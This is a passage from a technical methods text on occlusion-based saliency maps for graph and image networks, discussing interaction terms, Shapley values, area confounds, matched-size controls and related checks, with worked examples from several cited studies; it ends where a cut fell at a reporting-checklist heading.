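Converting the raw score to a probability can create an interaction that is absent from the raw score. In the earlier mesh example, every node contributes 0.1 to a raw score of 2, so I = 0 for any two regions. In probabilities, occluding the seven inner nodes lowers the output by 0.095, occluding the 12 nodes of the second ring lowers it by 0.191, and occluding both lowers it by 0.356, so I = +0.07. If the inner region instead has a radius of two hops and the ring covers hops three and four, occluding the inner region, the ring and both lowers the output by 0.356, 0.781 and 0.865 respectively, so I = −0.27. Both the positive and the negative interaction come from the sigmoid function alone, so the interaction term, like the radius curve, should use the raw score.

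The sign can also differ between inputs to the same network. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, trained networks on artificial data built from logical gates, so they knew which inputs each answer required. An AND gate returns "true" only if all its inputs are true, so a single false input is enough for the answer "false". If two inputs are true and the replacement value is false, replacing either one lowers the score of the answer "true" as much as replacing both, so I = −1. If two inputs are false and the replacement value is true, the score of the answer "false" drops only when both are replaced, so I = +1. Such cases can cancel when I is averaged over many participants or molecules, so the average should be reported with the share of participants or molecules that have each sign.

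Occlusion itself may lower I. Occluding only the inner region or only the ring creates an artificial border between A and B, which is absent when both regions hold the same constant. If the network's response to this border adds e to each separate score, I falls by 2e. On a regular triangular mesh, a border at seven hops crosses 90 edges, so the response could be considerable. Repeating all three occlusions with a second replacement value would help show whether a negative interaction comes from the data or from the border.

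Features from the inner region still pass through an occluded ring. Deleting the ring's nodes instead would cut the inner region off from the rest of the graph, and Δ(B) would then include the loss of whatever the inner region contributes to predictions beyond the ring.

### Dividing the interaction with Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, provide one way of assigning the whole effect to the two regions without favouring either. They average a region's contribution over every order in which one could remove the regions. With two regions there are two orders, so the weights in the general formula that Samek and colleagues give are both ½:

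φ(A) = ½ Δ(A) + ½ [Δ(A∪B) − Δ(B)] = Δ(A) + I/2

φ(B) = ½ Δ(B) + ½ [Δ(A∪B) − Δ(A)] = Δ(B) + I/2

Each region's value is its own occlusion score plus half the interaction I, and the two values add up to Δ(A∪B). If I = 0, the values are the occlusion scores.

In both toy models, though, each region gets a Shapley value of 0.5, calculated as 0 + 0.5 for max(a, b) and 1 − 0.5 for a·b. These values don't show that the regions are interchangeable in the first model and both indispensable in the second. A researcher who publishes Shapley values should also publish I or the three original scores.

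Schwenke and Atzmueller make a similar argument about reducing interactions to one score per input. They tested 14 methods and checked whether each input that an answer required scored higher than inputs that had no influence on any answer. None of the methods passed consistently, even on networks that had learned the task perfectly. KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, scored at least one required input no higher than an irrelevant one in 45% of cases, averaged over the classes. The best method, integrated gradients, did so in 26%. Some of KernelSHAP's failures may come from approximation error rather than from merging interactions. All the methods tended to perform poorly on XOR gates, where the effect of one input depends entirely on the others.

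Two regions require three occlusions per input, whereas r rings require 2^r − 1, or 15 for four rings. Treating every node as a separate region quickly becomes impossible without shortcuts. For a molecule of 30 atoms, exact values would take about a billion runs of the network. The method in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* uses the limit on interactions to reduce this to 7,693. Grouping the nodes into an inner region and a ring takes far fewer runs, but does not show which nodes within a region matter.

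The cortical-surface study already has two of the three scores, since it occluded neighbourhoods of different sizes and also the rest of the mesh. It lacks only the score for occluding the whole mesh. Because all participants share the same mesh, replacing every feature with constants makes their inputs identical, so one more pass would provide the missing predictions for everyone at every radius. The two curves would still cross at about 18 hops, because using Shapley values adds the same I/2 to both.

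For angles, the calculation must keep the direction of each change. If occluding A turns a prediction by 10° clockwise and occluding B turns it by 10° anticlockwise, occluding both may leave it unchanged. Signed angles then correctly give I = 0, because the effects add, whereas absolute angles give I = 0 − 10 − 10 = −20°, which wrongly indicates an interaction. Researchers should therefore compute I from signed changes at each node, then average the magnitude of I over the scored region.

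### Rings and discs around a galaxy

Outside graph networks, Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, occluded rings and discs around the same centre. A gravitational lens is a galaxy whose mass bends the light of a more distant galaxy behind it, often into arcs or a ring. Two image networks estimated the probability that a picture shows such a lens. Both were trained on simulated lenses, but one training set used only elliptical galaxies as non-lenses, while the other used a mixture that included spiral galaxies and stars.

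The researchers first set the pixels in a ring of fixed width to zero and varied the ring's radius. For both networks, the average score of the lenses fell most, to about 75%, when the ring started 1.3 arcseconds from the centre. That is a typical distance for the bent light. Rings at radii from 0.5 to 1.7 arcseconds lowered the score by more than 10%. (The paper gives the width of the rings as five pixels in one place and three in another. The gap it reports, from 1.3 to 2.1 arcseconds, corresponds to three.)

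The number of occluded pixels cannot explain this peak. A ring of fixed width covers more pixels as its radius grows, yet the effect shrank beyond the peak. Part of the decline may come from replacing occluded pixels with zero, because the sky far from a galaxy is mostly dark and zeroing it may change little.

In a second experiment, Jacobs and colleagues zeroed a disc of growing radius. For the network trained against elliptical galaxies, the average lens score was 0.85 with a disc of 0.9 arcseconds and 0.12 with a disc of 2 arcseconds. The smaller disc had therefore removed only about 15% of the score, and most of the fall happened between 0.9 and 2 arcseconds. Jacobs and colleagues infer that about 85% of the information this network uses lies within 1 arcsecond, but 0.85 is the score that remained after the occlusion.

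Subtracting the two disc scores would attribute a fall of 0.73 to this band. The ring from 1.3 to 2.1 arcseconds has about 85% of the band's area, but zeroing it alone lowered the score by only about 0.25. The ring and the band do not coincide, so the gap between 0.73 and 0.25 is not an exact interaction term, but it is large enough to make a positive interaction likely. With the centre intact, the network could still recognise most lenses from the remaining light. The scores are probabilities, so saturation could have produced some of the gap, and comparing the raw scores would show how much.

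Neither rings nor discs made the networks less certain about non-lenses. Jacobs and colleagues take this as support for their view that the networks rely on the bent light. But a network that labelled every unfamiliar picture as a non-lens would give the same result, and a galaxy with a hole in the middle is unfamiliar. The ring experiment is stronger evidence, because rings of every radius look artificial but only those that cover the expected position of the bent light had a large effect.

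### Tissue layers in scans of the back

Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025), in *LAYER*, occluded pairs of regions as well as single ones. They studied myofascial pain, which comes from muscle and the soft tissue around it, in 113 people, 72 of whom had chronic low back pain. The data were 2,613 three-dimensional B-mode ultrasound scans, which show tissue structure. Of these, 1,392 had a matching shear-wave scan, which measures stiffness.

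One network divided each scan into six layers: skin, superficial fat, a superficial membrane, deep fat, a deep membrane and muscle. Another network predicted whether the person had myofascial pain. The researchers zeroed one layer at a time and recorded the absolute change in the log-odds, the network's output before it is converted to a probability. A thick layer might cause a large change just because of its size, so they also divided each change by the layer's volume.

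| Scan type | Highest scores | After division by volume (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| B-mode | deep membrane 0.420, muscle 0.279, deep fat 0.209 | skin 37.83, superficial fat 21.15; muscle lowest |
| Shear-wave | muscle 0.625, deep membrane 0.180 | muscle still highest, at 5.21 |

For B-mode scans, the division moved skin to the top and muscle from second place to last. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the muscle's apparent importance there mainly reflects its volume. For shear-wave scans, the order of the layers stayed the same, so the finding that muscle matters most holds for both scores. The first column shows how much the prediction changes without a layer, and the second shows how much it changes per unit of tissue, so skin can lead the second column despite having a smaller total effect than the deep membrane.

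The researchers also repeated the analysis on a network with random weights, and the average score fell from 0.125 to 0.00008. The original scores therefore depend on what the network learned. The test does not show whether volume influenced the ranking, because a network that barely responds to its input could still respond most to the largest layer.

With both scan types combined, muscle scored 0.317, and the scores of the other five layers added up to 0.316. Zeng and colleagues take this as a challenge to the usual focus on muscle. But the second number adds scores from five separate occlusions, so it equals the layers' joint effect only if they do not interact. Occluding all five at once would have measured that effect directly.

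Their own results indicate that layers do interact. For each pair, they occluded both layers and calculated

interaction score = [S(i, j) − S(i) − S(j)] / [S(i) + S(j)]

where S is the absolute change in the log-odds. In shear-wave scans, the score was positive for the deep membrane and muscle. It was negative for skin with superficial fat, and for superficial fat with the superficial membrane. Interactions are not surprising in this network, because it multiplies each scan by a map of weights that it calculates from the scan itself. Occluding one layer can thus change the weights on another.

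Zeng and colleagues call a positive score synergy and a negative score redundancy. The toy models show why these names can mislead. With max(a, b), the numerator is positive because either region can substitute for the other, which most readers would call redundancy. With a·b, the score is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, although the output depends on having both regions. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* also uses the terms synergy and redundancy, but for the effect of adding nodes rather than removing them. When all other nodes are present, its pairwise term equals −I, so its labels fit both toy models. The positive score for the deep membrane and muscle may therefore mean that the network can use either layer when the other is missing.

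The negative scores are harder to interpret because the formula uses absolute changes. Two layers that change the prediction in opposite directions get a negative score even if their effects are additive, as in the example of the two angles. Opposite effects cannot explain the positive score for the deep membrane and muscle, since they would have lowered it.

Dividing also makes the formula least stable when the two layers can completely replace each other, because both separate scores are then close to zero and the ratio becomes extremely large. The undivided term I does not have this problem and keeps the unit of the raw score.

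### Inside and outside the scored region

When a network makes a prediction at every node, the boundary of the scored region also matters. The occluded neighbourhood may lie inside that region, outside it or across its boundary. A node's own features usually affect its prediction more than any one neighbour's features do, so a centre in or near the scored region can score higher simply because more of the occluded nodes are ones whose predictions count.

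A long row of identical nodes shows this. Every feature is 1, and each node's prediction is its own feature plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The scored region is five consecutive nodes. Each occlusion covers a centre and its two neighbours, with c = 0.

| Position of the centre | Occluded nodes in the scored region | Score | Score from nodes inside | Score from nodes outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
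| Middle of the region | 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Next to the middle | 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| End of the region | 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| One node outside | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Two nodes outside | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Three nodes outside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map has a clear peak over the scored region, although no node is more informative than any other. Most of the peak comes from the overlap between the occluded area and the scored region. The inside part divided by the number of occluded nodes inside the region is nearly constant, between 0.25 and 0.30.

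The last two columns show the scores from occluding the inner region and the outer ring of each neighbourhood separately. These scores add up to the full score because the example is linear. In a real network they may not, so a complete report would give both scores, their interaction and the number of nodes in each part.

Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, separated a region from its surroundings for networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. Their method searches for the smallest part of the image that preserves the prediction in a chosen region, and measures the loss as an average over that region. To study context alone, they left the region's own pixels intact and searched only outside it. In one photograph, a network labelled a cow as a horse. The saliency map showed that the error came from the surroundings,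 and the network labelled the animal correctly once the researchers removed those surroundings. They attribute the error to training images in which horses appeared on roads more often than cows did.

The equivalent on a graph is to leave the scored region's features intact and occlude only the part of each neighbourhood outside it. The map then shows which surroundings the predictions depend on, with no contribution from overlap. It can still miss surroundings that are redundant with each other. Hoyer and colleagues' search has a related weakness, because the smallest sufficient context needs only one of two interchangeable parts.

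Dividing the predictions into two groups, instead of dividing the occluded nodes, also separates the effects and needs no additional passes. The first group's average covers the scored nodes whose own features the occlusion replaced, and the second covers the scored nodes it left intact. In the example, the averages are 1.33 and 0.25 for a centre in the middle of the region, and 1.38 and 0.08 for a centre at its end. The first average hardly changes with position, which again shows that the peak in the map comes from overlap. The second depends on how many intact nodes lie close to the occlusion, so it is not a usable measure of importance without that number.

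Overlap is another explanation, alongside the network's limited reach, for why the highest scores in the cortical-surface study lay over the scored region. The researchers could apply the second method to their existing predictions. To calculate an interaction term in the same way, they would have to average all three changes over the same vertices. The three occlusions (the inner region, the ring and both together) replace different features, so dividing the predictions afresh for each one would compare different parts of the cortex. A fixed division avoids this, with one average over the scored vertices inside the whole neighbourhood and another over those outside it.

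## Testing and correcting for occluded area

Large occlusions usually change a network's output more than small ones, whatever they cover. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) make this point about images in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, and for this reason they look for small changes to the input that have large effects. Graph saliency maps often compare occlusions of different sizes, so part of their pattern may come from size alone (the area confound).

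### Between radii and within one map

The confound can appear when a researcher compares two radii, because the larger one covers more nodes. It can also appear within a single map, because neighbourhoods with the same k differ in size near borders and hubs. For example, at k = 2 a neighbourhood centred on a straight mesh border has 12 nodes, compared with 19 for one centred in the interior.

Two neighbourhoods with the same number of nodes can cover different areas. Fitting a standard mesh to a person's cortex stretches the mesh in some places and compresses it in others, so 331 vertices may cover more square millimetres in one fold than in the next, or in one person than in another. The network of Ribeiro and colleagues receives the same vertex positions for every participant, so a person's own surface area affects the computation only through any effect it has on curvature and myelin.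 The difference in area matters when a researcher uses the saliency map to claim how much cortex the network uses.

Superpixels raise a similar problem. In *SPX-GNN*, Pala and Navdar (2025) divided chest X-rays into superpixels, made each one a node and connected those that touched. To explain a diagnosis of tuberculosis, they set the features of one node at a time to zero and recorded the fall in the predicted probability. Because the superpixels can differ in size, these occlusions can cover different amounts of the image.

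Dividing these scores by the number of pixels would be a mistake, because the network averages over nodes at the end and gives a large superpixel the same weight as a small one. Size can still affect the scores indirectly, since a large superpixel tends to have more neighbours. In this type of network, the weight of a message between two nodes is 1/√(d₁d₂), where each d is a node's number of neighbours plus one. If the surrounding superpixels have six neighbours each, one layer spreads a total weight of 1.18 from a superpixel with nine neighbours and 0.88 from one with four. The one with nine therefore has about a third more influence, even if their contents are identical.

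### Plotting scores against node counts

The simplest test is to plot each centre's score against the number of nodes in its neighbourhood, separately for each radius. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the centres, summarises each plot in one number. The map passes if the correlation is close to zero and fails if scores rise steadily with node count. In the earlier example, where every node contributes 0.01, centres on the border score 0.12 at k = 2, centres one row further in score 0.16, and all others score 0.19, so the scores rank the centres in exactly the same order as their node counts.

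Most centres on a large mesh have complete neighbourhoods, so the correlation depends on the minority near the border. The plot should show the number of centres at each count. It should also separate centres by their distance from the scored region, because the network's limited reach also lowers the scores of distant centres.

A single important node can produce a positive or negative correlation between a centre's score and the number of nodes occluded. If a node that contributes 0.5 lies deep inside the mesh, every centre within two hops of it scores 0.5 and has 19 nodes in its neighbourhood, while all the border centres score zero, so the correlation is positive. If the node lies on the border, 12 centres score 0.5 and nine of them have incomplete neighbourhoods, so the correlation is negative. In both cases, the number of occluded nodes does not affect the score of a centre whose neighbourhood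 includes the important node.

### When size carries information

A correlation between saliency score and occluded area does not prove a confound, because widely spread information can also produce one. If a prediction depends a little on every node, a neighbourhood of 19 nodes contains more of what the network uses than a neighbourhood of 12. Its higher score is then correct for the neighbourhood as a whole, but does not show that the node at its centre is more important.

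A network can even learn to use size as its signal. Park, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based detection of temporal changes in MR-Linac images*, trained networks to decide which of two MRI scans came first during radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Most of the 761 patients had five treatments, usually two days apart. Between the first and last scans the prostate grew and the bladder shrank, so the researchers changed the input to test whether organ size was a confounder. The table gives the resulting accuracy for a model trained on first and last scans and for one trained on all pairs.

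| Input | First and last scans | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete scans | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Both organs covered along their outlines | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Both organs covered with boxes | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Only the two organs visible | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Only the outline of the prostate | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Only the outline of the bladder | 0.74 | 0.62 |

A model given only the outline of the prostate, with no image inside it, reached 90% accuracy on first and last scans. Park and colleagues conclude that prostate size is a major contributor to the predictions and that brightness also contributes. Since the prostate grew during treatment, a correction that removed every effect of size would remove real information.

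Covering an organ along its outline, as in this experiment, leaves a hole of the same shape, so the network can still infer the organ's size. Accuracy fell much further with boxes, which hide the outline. But boxes also cover tissue around the organs, and the study did not test boxes of equal size elsewhere in the scan, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from covering that extra tissue. Occlusions on a graph can leave the same kind of hole if they follow regions drawn separately for each person. A k-hop neighbourhood on a shared mesh avoids this problem because its outline is the same for everyone.

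Swapping patches between participants can help distinguish the effect of losing information from the network's reaction to the disturbance. For a network that predicts a baby's age from its cortex, the researcher replaces a patch with one from another baby of the same age, and then with one from a baby of a different age. Both swaps replace the same number of nodes and create similar borders, but only the second introduces the wrong age information. If both change the prediction equally, the network is responding to the disturbance. If the different-age patch has a much larger effect, and the difference grows with patch size, the information is spread over the area and the correlation with size is genuine.

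### Matched-size controls

A matched-size control occludes the same number of nodes elsewhere in the graph. A contiguous control is a connected patch of the same shape, while a scattered control consists of nodes drawn at random from the whole graph. The two controls test different things, as the next table shows for a 19-node occlusion on a mesh of 1,000 nodes. Control values are averages over many random positions, except in the last row, where each contiguous control covers one complete patch.

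| What the network uses | Occlusion under test | Contiguous control | Scattered control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node equally | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| One node inside the tested area | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One patch of 19 interchangeable nodes, in the tested area | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Such patches all over the mesh | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A score passes if it is higher than the scores of nearly all the contiguous controls. If it exceeds only those of the scattered controls, as in the last row, the network depends on compact patches in general and the tested location is not special. Using scattered controls alone would miss this. Scattered controls also create many more artificial borders. A 19-node hexagon has 30 edges to nodes outside it, while 19 non-adjacent nodes have 114, so a large effect from scattered nodes may be a response to those borders.

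With 99 controls, the tested location has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring above all of them if it is no different from the others. The controls take 990 passes for 10 participants. Centres with the same node count can share controls if they are also at a similar distance from the scored region.

Matching for distance is difficult when the occlusion lies inside the scored region, as the highest-scoring occlusions did in the cortical-surface study, because a control elsewhere overlaps fewer scored nodes. One solution is to move the scored region together with the occlusion. On the cortical surface, one could occlude a patch in the ventral (lower) part of early visual cortex and average the changes over a ventral region of the same size and shape. If ventral patches affected ventral predictions as much as dorsal patches affect dorsal ones, the high dorsal scores would not be evidence of anything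 particular to dorsal anatomy.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) used controls of this kind in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They studied image classifiers that first score concepts such as "curved beak" and then predict a bird's species. If the beak determines the score for "curved beak", blurring the beak should lower that score more than blurring something else. They blurred the body part that belongs to each concept and compared the drop in the concept's score with the drops from random masks and from masks over unrelated parts.

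In a model that computes each concept score from a small image patch, blurring the right part lowered the score by 0.437 on average, which was 0.355 more than random masks did. In a concept embedding model, which also keeps internal information about each concept besides its score, the fall was only 0.034, or 0.017 more than with random masks. Subtracting the contrasts gives the effect of each control:

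| Model | Concept's own part | Unrelated part | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local patches | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 |
| Concept embedding | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

The two models score concepts on different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In the local model, blurring the concept's own part lowered the score about five times as much as a random mask did, but only about one and a half times as much as blurring an unrelated part. Blurring the wrong part of the bird therefore produces most of the same fall. Comparing only with random masks would have made the concept scores look much more specific than they are.

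The contrast of 0.355 rules out mask size as an explanation only if the random masks were as large as the masks over the parts, and Saralajew and colleagues do not state the size of the random masks. Mask size matters for this model because the concept score is the maximum over all patches. A mask can lower the score only if it touches the highest-scoring patch, and a larger mask is more likely to do so.

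Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135. Size is a less likely explanation for this difference, because a bird's head is usually smaller than its body, so an effect of area would tend to make the drop for the head smaller. The researchers found that the model often used the head as evidence for body, wing and tail concepts, because every image of a species had the same concept labels during training and the head identifies the species well.

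### Changing the radius

A map dominated by a few important places should rank the centres similarly at adjacent radii. To test this, a researcher computes the map at two adjacent radii and correlates the ranks, using only centres with complete neighbourhoods at the larger radius. Including the other centres would artificially raise the correlation, because centres near the border have fewer nodes at both radii.

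Scores at two neighbourhood sizes will agree to some extent because the larger neighbourhood contains the smaller one. If the nodes contribute independently at random, the expected correlation between the scores is √(n₁/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the node counts of the smaller and larger neighbourhoods. On a triangular mesh this gives 0.61 between k = 1 and k = 2, 0.72 between k = 2 and k = 3, and 0.78 between k = 3 and k = 4. A map passes if its correlation is clearly above these values, since contributions with no spatial pattern would also produce them.

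A low correlation can have causes other than occluded area. If a ring cancels the effect of the nodes inside it, the ranking can change completely between two radii even though the network responds to a real pattern. Occluding the inner region and the ring separately can check for this. Until this is checked, a claim that a centre is important should include the radius at which it holds.

### Randomising the weights

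A network with random weights has learned nothing about the task, so any pattern in its saliency map must come from the architecture, the graph and the input values. Fong and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some gradient-based methods produce the same map regardless of the network's parameters. Occlusion is less prone to this problem because it measures the output directly. But training does not change the number of layers, the scored region or the node counts, and all three affect the map.

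The test keeps the architecture and the occlusions, replaces the trained weights with random ones and recomputes the map. Using several random networks is better than using one. Their outputs may be on a very different scale from the trained network's, so the maps should be compared by rank. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer is an alternative that preserves their overall size.

The trained map passes the test if its high-scoring centres do not stand out in the random maps. If the maps look alike, geometry could explain the pattern, although important nodes might also lie where geometry favours high scores. In that case, the centres where the trained and random maps differ are the most informative. For the cortical surface, mapping five random networks would take 54,900 passes, as many as the main maps of the five trained networks.

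### Selecting and testing on separate data

Comparing the highest-scoring centre with controls is biased if the same data were used to choose that centre. The highest of 100 independent noisy scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average by chance. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for graphs built from EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp. It uses a saliency map to select a high-scoring and a low-scoring set of nodes, then tests whether the average feature values differ between them. An ordinary test finds too many differences because noise in the features also influenced the selection. The paper's method calculates the p-value conditional on the selection, which restores the intended rate of false positives.

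This test compares the features of the nodes, not the effect of occluding them, so a significant result does not show that the network relies on the selected set. The warning about selection still applies to occlusion. Nishino and colleagues point out that researchers cannot use separate data for selection and testing when a map explains a single input. For a map averaged over participants, a researcher can split the data, for example by selecting the top centres in five of 10 test participants and comparing those centres with matched-size controls in the other five.

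### Dividing by the number of nodes

Dividing each score by the number of occluded nodes fully corrects for occluded area when every node contributes the same amount, including at borders. If one node is responsible for the whole effect, its uncorrected score stays at 0.5, but its corrected score falls from 0.026 at k = 2 to 0.014 at k = 3 and 0.008 at k = 4, even though the network depends on the node just as much.

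The next table shows this for three of the earlier examples, at k = 2, 3 and 4. It includes division by the square root of the node count, which suits contributions whose signs are random.

| Contributions | Raw score | Divided by n | Divided by √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 from every node | 0.19, 0.37, 0.61 | 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 | 0.044, 0.061, 0.078 |
| 0.01 or −0.01 at random (typical size) | 0.044, 0.061, 0.078 | 0.0023, 0.0016, 0.0013 | 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 |
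| 0.5 from one node | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.026, 0.014, 0.008 | 0.115, 0.082, 0.064 |

Each row needs a different correction, and the single-node row needs none. Choosing a divisor therefore assumes how the information is distributed, which is what the map is supposed to show.

Dividing by the number of occluded nodes can also create a pattern within one map. Suppose the important node lies on a straight border. At k = 2, all 12 centres whose neighbourhoods include it have a raw score of 0.5. After division, centres on the border score 0.042 and those two rows further in score 0.026, so the border looks 60% more important because its neighbourhoods contain fewer unimportant nodes. A per-node score is an average density, like the volume-adjusted scores for tissue layers in *LAYER*, and should be labelled as one.

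### Averages over a large output

Averaging over the scored region also divides by area, in this case the area of the output, so scores for regions of different sizes are not comparable. In the earlier row of identical nodes, occluding three nodes in the middle of a five-node region lowers its predictions by 4.5 in total, or 0.90 on average. With a 10-node scored region, the same occlusion gives an average of 0.45.

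In *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2026) met this problem with gradient saliency instead of occlusion. Their networks outline lesions in brain scans, and each lesion has its own saliency map showing which input voxels affect its outline. They first averaged the gradients over all of the lesion's output voxels. In a large lesion, a voxel at one end has little influence on the prediction at the other end, so the average was systematically lower than in a small lesion. They replaced the average with the gradient of largest magnitude, keeping its sign. In their example, an extensive lesion then had values comparable to those of a smaller one.

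The maximum is biased in the opposite direction, because a larger region provides more chances for an extreme value. For normally distributed noise, the largest of 10 independent values is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100 is 2.5 above it. This bias matters for one of the study's main findings, that peak saliency could help identify the network's errors. The median peak was 0.465 in lesion-free control spheres, 1.202 in missed lesions, 1.630 in false detections and 1.997 in correct detections.

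The control spheres had a volume of 93 mm³, close to the average lesion, so size is unlikely to account for the fourfold gap between them and correct detections. Size may explain some of the smaller gap between false and correct detections. Spagnolo and colleagues think the false detections may be relatively small, which would lower their peaks if the maximum grows with size. Comparing false and correct detections of equal volume would show how much of the gap remains.

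The total, average and maximum change together describe a scored region on a graph much better than any one of them does. The total does not shrink when the region gains nodes that the occlusion cannot reach, and the maximum shows whether the change is concentrated at a few nodes.

### Occluding equal amounts

A researcher can make all the occlusions the same size instead of adjusting scores afterwards. To equalise node counts, the researcher grows each occlusion outwards from its centre, one ring at a time, until it reaches the target number. If the last ring has too many nodes, the researcher chooses among them at random and averages the scores over several draws.

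This makes the spatial resolution uneven. An occlusion centred on an interior mesh node reaches 19 nodes at exactly two hops, but one centred on a straight border covers only 12 nodes within two hops and has to include seven of the 10 nodes in the third ring. Hubs are harder to handle because they have so many direct neighbours. In the gene network, a 19-node occlusion centred on TP53 would include 18 of its more than 2,000 direct neighbours, and another draw would select almost completely different ones.

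Correcting for surface area means growing each occlusion until its vertices cover a fixed number of square millimetres. Suppose each vertex represents 2 mm² in one part of the cortex and 4 mm² in another. An occlusion of 200 mm² then covers 100 vertices in the first part and 50 in the second. If every vertex contributes equally to the output, the correction makes the first score twice as high as the second. Equal surface area is appropriate for comparing amounts of cortex, but equal vertex counts are better for studying what the network uses.

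Dividing the whole input into equal parts takes fewer passes. *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* (Alishiri and Arzani, 2026) used four equal zones to study blood flow in a brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. An image network predicted the friction of the blood against part of the vessel wall from a 36 × 36 grid of flow speeds. The researchers set one zone at a time to zero and recorded the increase in squared error, which was largest for zone 3. An approximation to Shapley values also ranked zone 3 highest.

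Each zone contains 324 grid points, so zone size cannot explain this result. However, high flow speeds occurred mainly in Zone 3, so replacing them with zero changed the input more there than elsewhere. Repeating the test with the average speed as the replacement value would show whether Zone 3 still ranks first.

Alishiri and Arzani also trained a separate model whose output is an exact sum of contributions from the zones. The contribution from Zone 3 again correlated most strongly with the total, but the lower ranks differed. Occlusion and the Shapley approximation ranked Zone 1 second and Zone 4 last, while the correlations reversed these two. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the methods measure importance. The difference between the two models may also be a reason.

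The additive model also gave better evidence against a purely geometric explanation. With the same four zones, the leading zone changed with the quantity predicted: Zone 3 for maximum friction, Zone 1 for average friction, and Zone 2 for a measure of how the direction of the friction varies. A bias due only to the shape or position of the zones would favour the same zone each time. Graph researchers can use this test whenever they have models for several outputs on one graph.

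The number of zones also affects the result. With two zones, the main pattern fell in one or the other depending on the direction of the cut, and with nine it spread over several adjacent zones. Using zones of equal size removes differences in size within a partition, but the boundaries can still divide an important structure. Shifting the boundaries and repeating the occlusions would show whether this has happened.

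### Subtraction and regression

When only one node is important, subtracting the average score of matched-size controls works better than division. On a mesh of 1,000 nodes, contiguous controls score about 0.01 on average at k = 2 and 0.03 at k = 4, because they occasionally cover the important node. The corrected scores are 0.49 and 0.47, close to the original 0.5. When all nodes contribute equally, subtraction gives zero at every radius.

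A network that uses the whole input evenly would have a corrected score of zero everywhere, although it depends on every part. The corrected score only measures how much more a place matters than other places, so the average control should be reported with it. The subtraction, like the radius curve, should use the raw score.

Instead of using controls, the researcher can fit a regression that predicts each neighbourhood's score from its node count, and perhaps from its distance to the scored region, and keep the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This needs no extra passes, but it attributes to size any effect that varies with size. Suppose hub neighbourhoods have 100 nodes and score 0.9, while all others have 10 nodes and score 0.1. The fitted line passes through both groups, so the differences are all zero, even if the hubs do carry the information.

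In the gene network, the ranking of genes had a correlation of 0.72 with their number of neighbours. A linear regression on that number would remove about half of the variation in the ranking, whether that variation came from the method or from biology. Regression is therefore useful for checking which conclusions still hold without that variation, but the residuals should not replace the original map.

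### Optimising a mask under an area limit

Fong and colleagues fix the mask's area a and search for an extremal perturbation, the mask with the greatest effect among all sufficiently smooth masks of that area. Their mask marks the part of the image to keep, and the method blurs the rest. An earlier method from the same group maximised the network's output minus penalties for the mask's area and roughness, so its result depended on the penalty weights, which have no natural values.

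The search needs a way to enforce the area. It sorts the mask values and compares them with a list that has the desired proportion of ones. For a graph of five nodes and an area of 40%, the target is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. If the current mask values, once sorted, are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the penalty is

0² + 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.15

A large weight on this penalty forces the mask towards the right number of zeros and ones. The calculation doesn't require a grid of pixels, so it also works for nodes.

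The smoothness condition carries over to graphs less directly. In the image method, each nearby value is multiplied by a factor that shrinks with distance, and the mask value is the largest result. On a graph, distance could be the number of hops. If the factor is 1 at zero hops and 0.5 at one hop, selecting a single node gives it a mask value of 1 and its neighbours 0.5.

Repeating the search for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% shows how the effect depends on size. In one example, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher class score than the complete image. Blurring the 20% that the search selected lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. Area alone cannot explain this result, because also blurring the remaining 80% had almost no further effect.

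A simpler sweep needs no optimisation. Spagnolo and colleagues blanked out everything except a lesion, then restored the surrounding tissue in 35 steps, up to 35 mm from the lesion's edge. For two of their three networks, the prediction score stopped rising at about 12 to 15 mm. Around a spherical lesion of 100 mm³, the visible volume grows more than ninefold between 15 and 35 mm, so the score did not simply rise with visible volume. However, the scores were probabilities, so saturation could have hidden further increases.

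Fong and colleagues take the smallest optimised mask that reaches a chosen output and infer that no smaller mask would be enough. This holds only among their smooth masks, and only if the search found the best mask of each size, which gradient descent does not guarantee. The smoothness condition also excludes evidence scattered over many separate nodes. Like the context search of Hoyer and colleagues, the method can miss one of two interchangeable regions.

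The method also requires more computation. With 1,600 steps for each of six areas, one input takes 9,600 forward and backward passes, and 10 participants take 96,000. The method produces a set of nodes for each area rather than a score for each centre. It is most useful as an independent check on whether the top of an occlusion map coincides with the most influential region of the same size.

### Reporting checklist

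A published saliency map should come with the following information:

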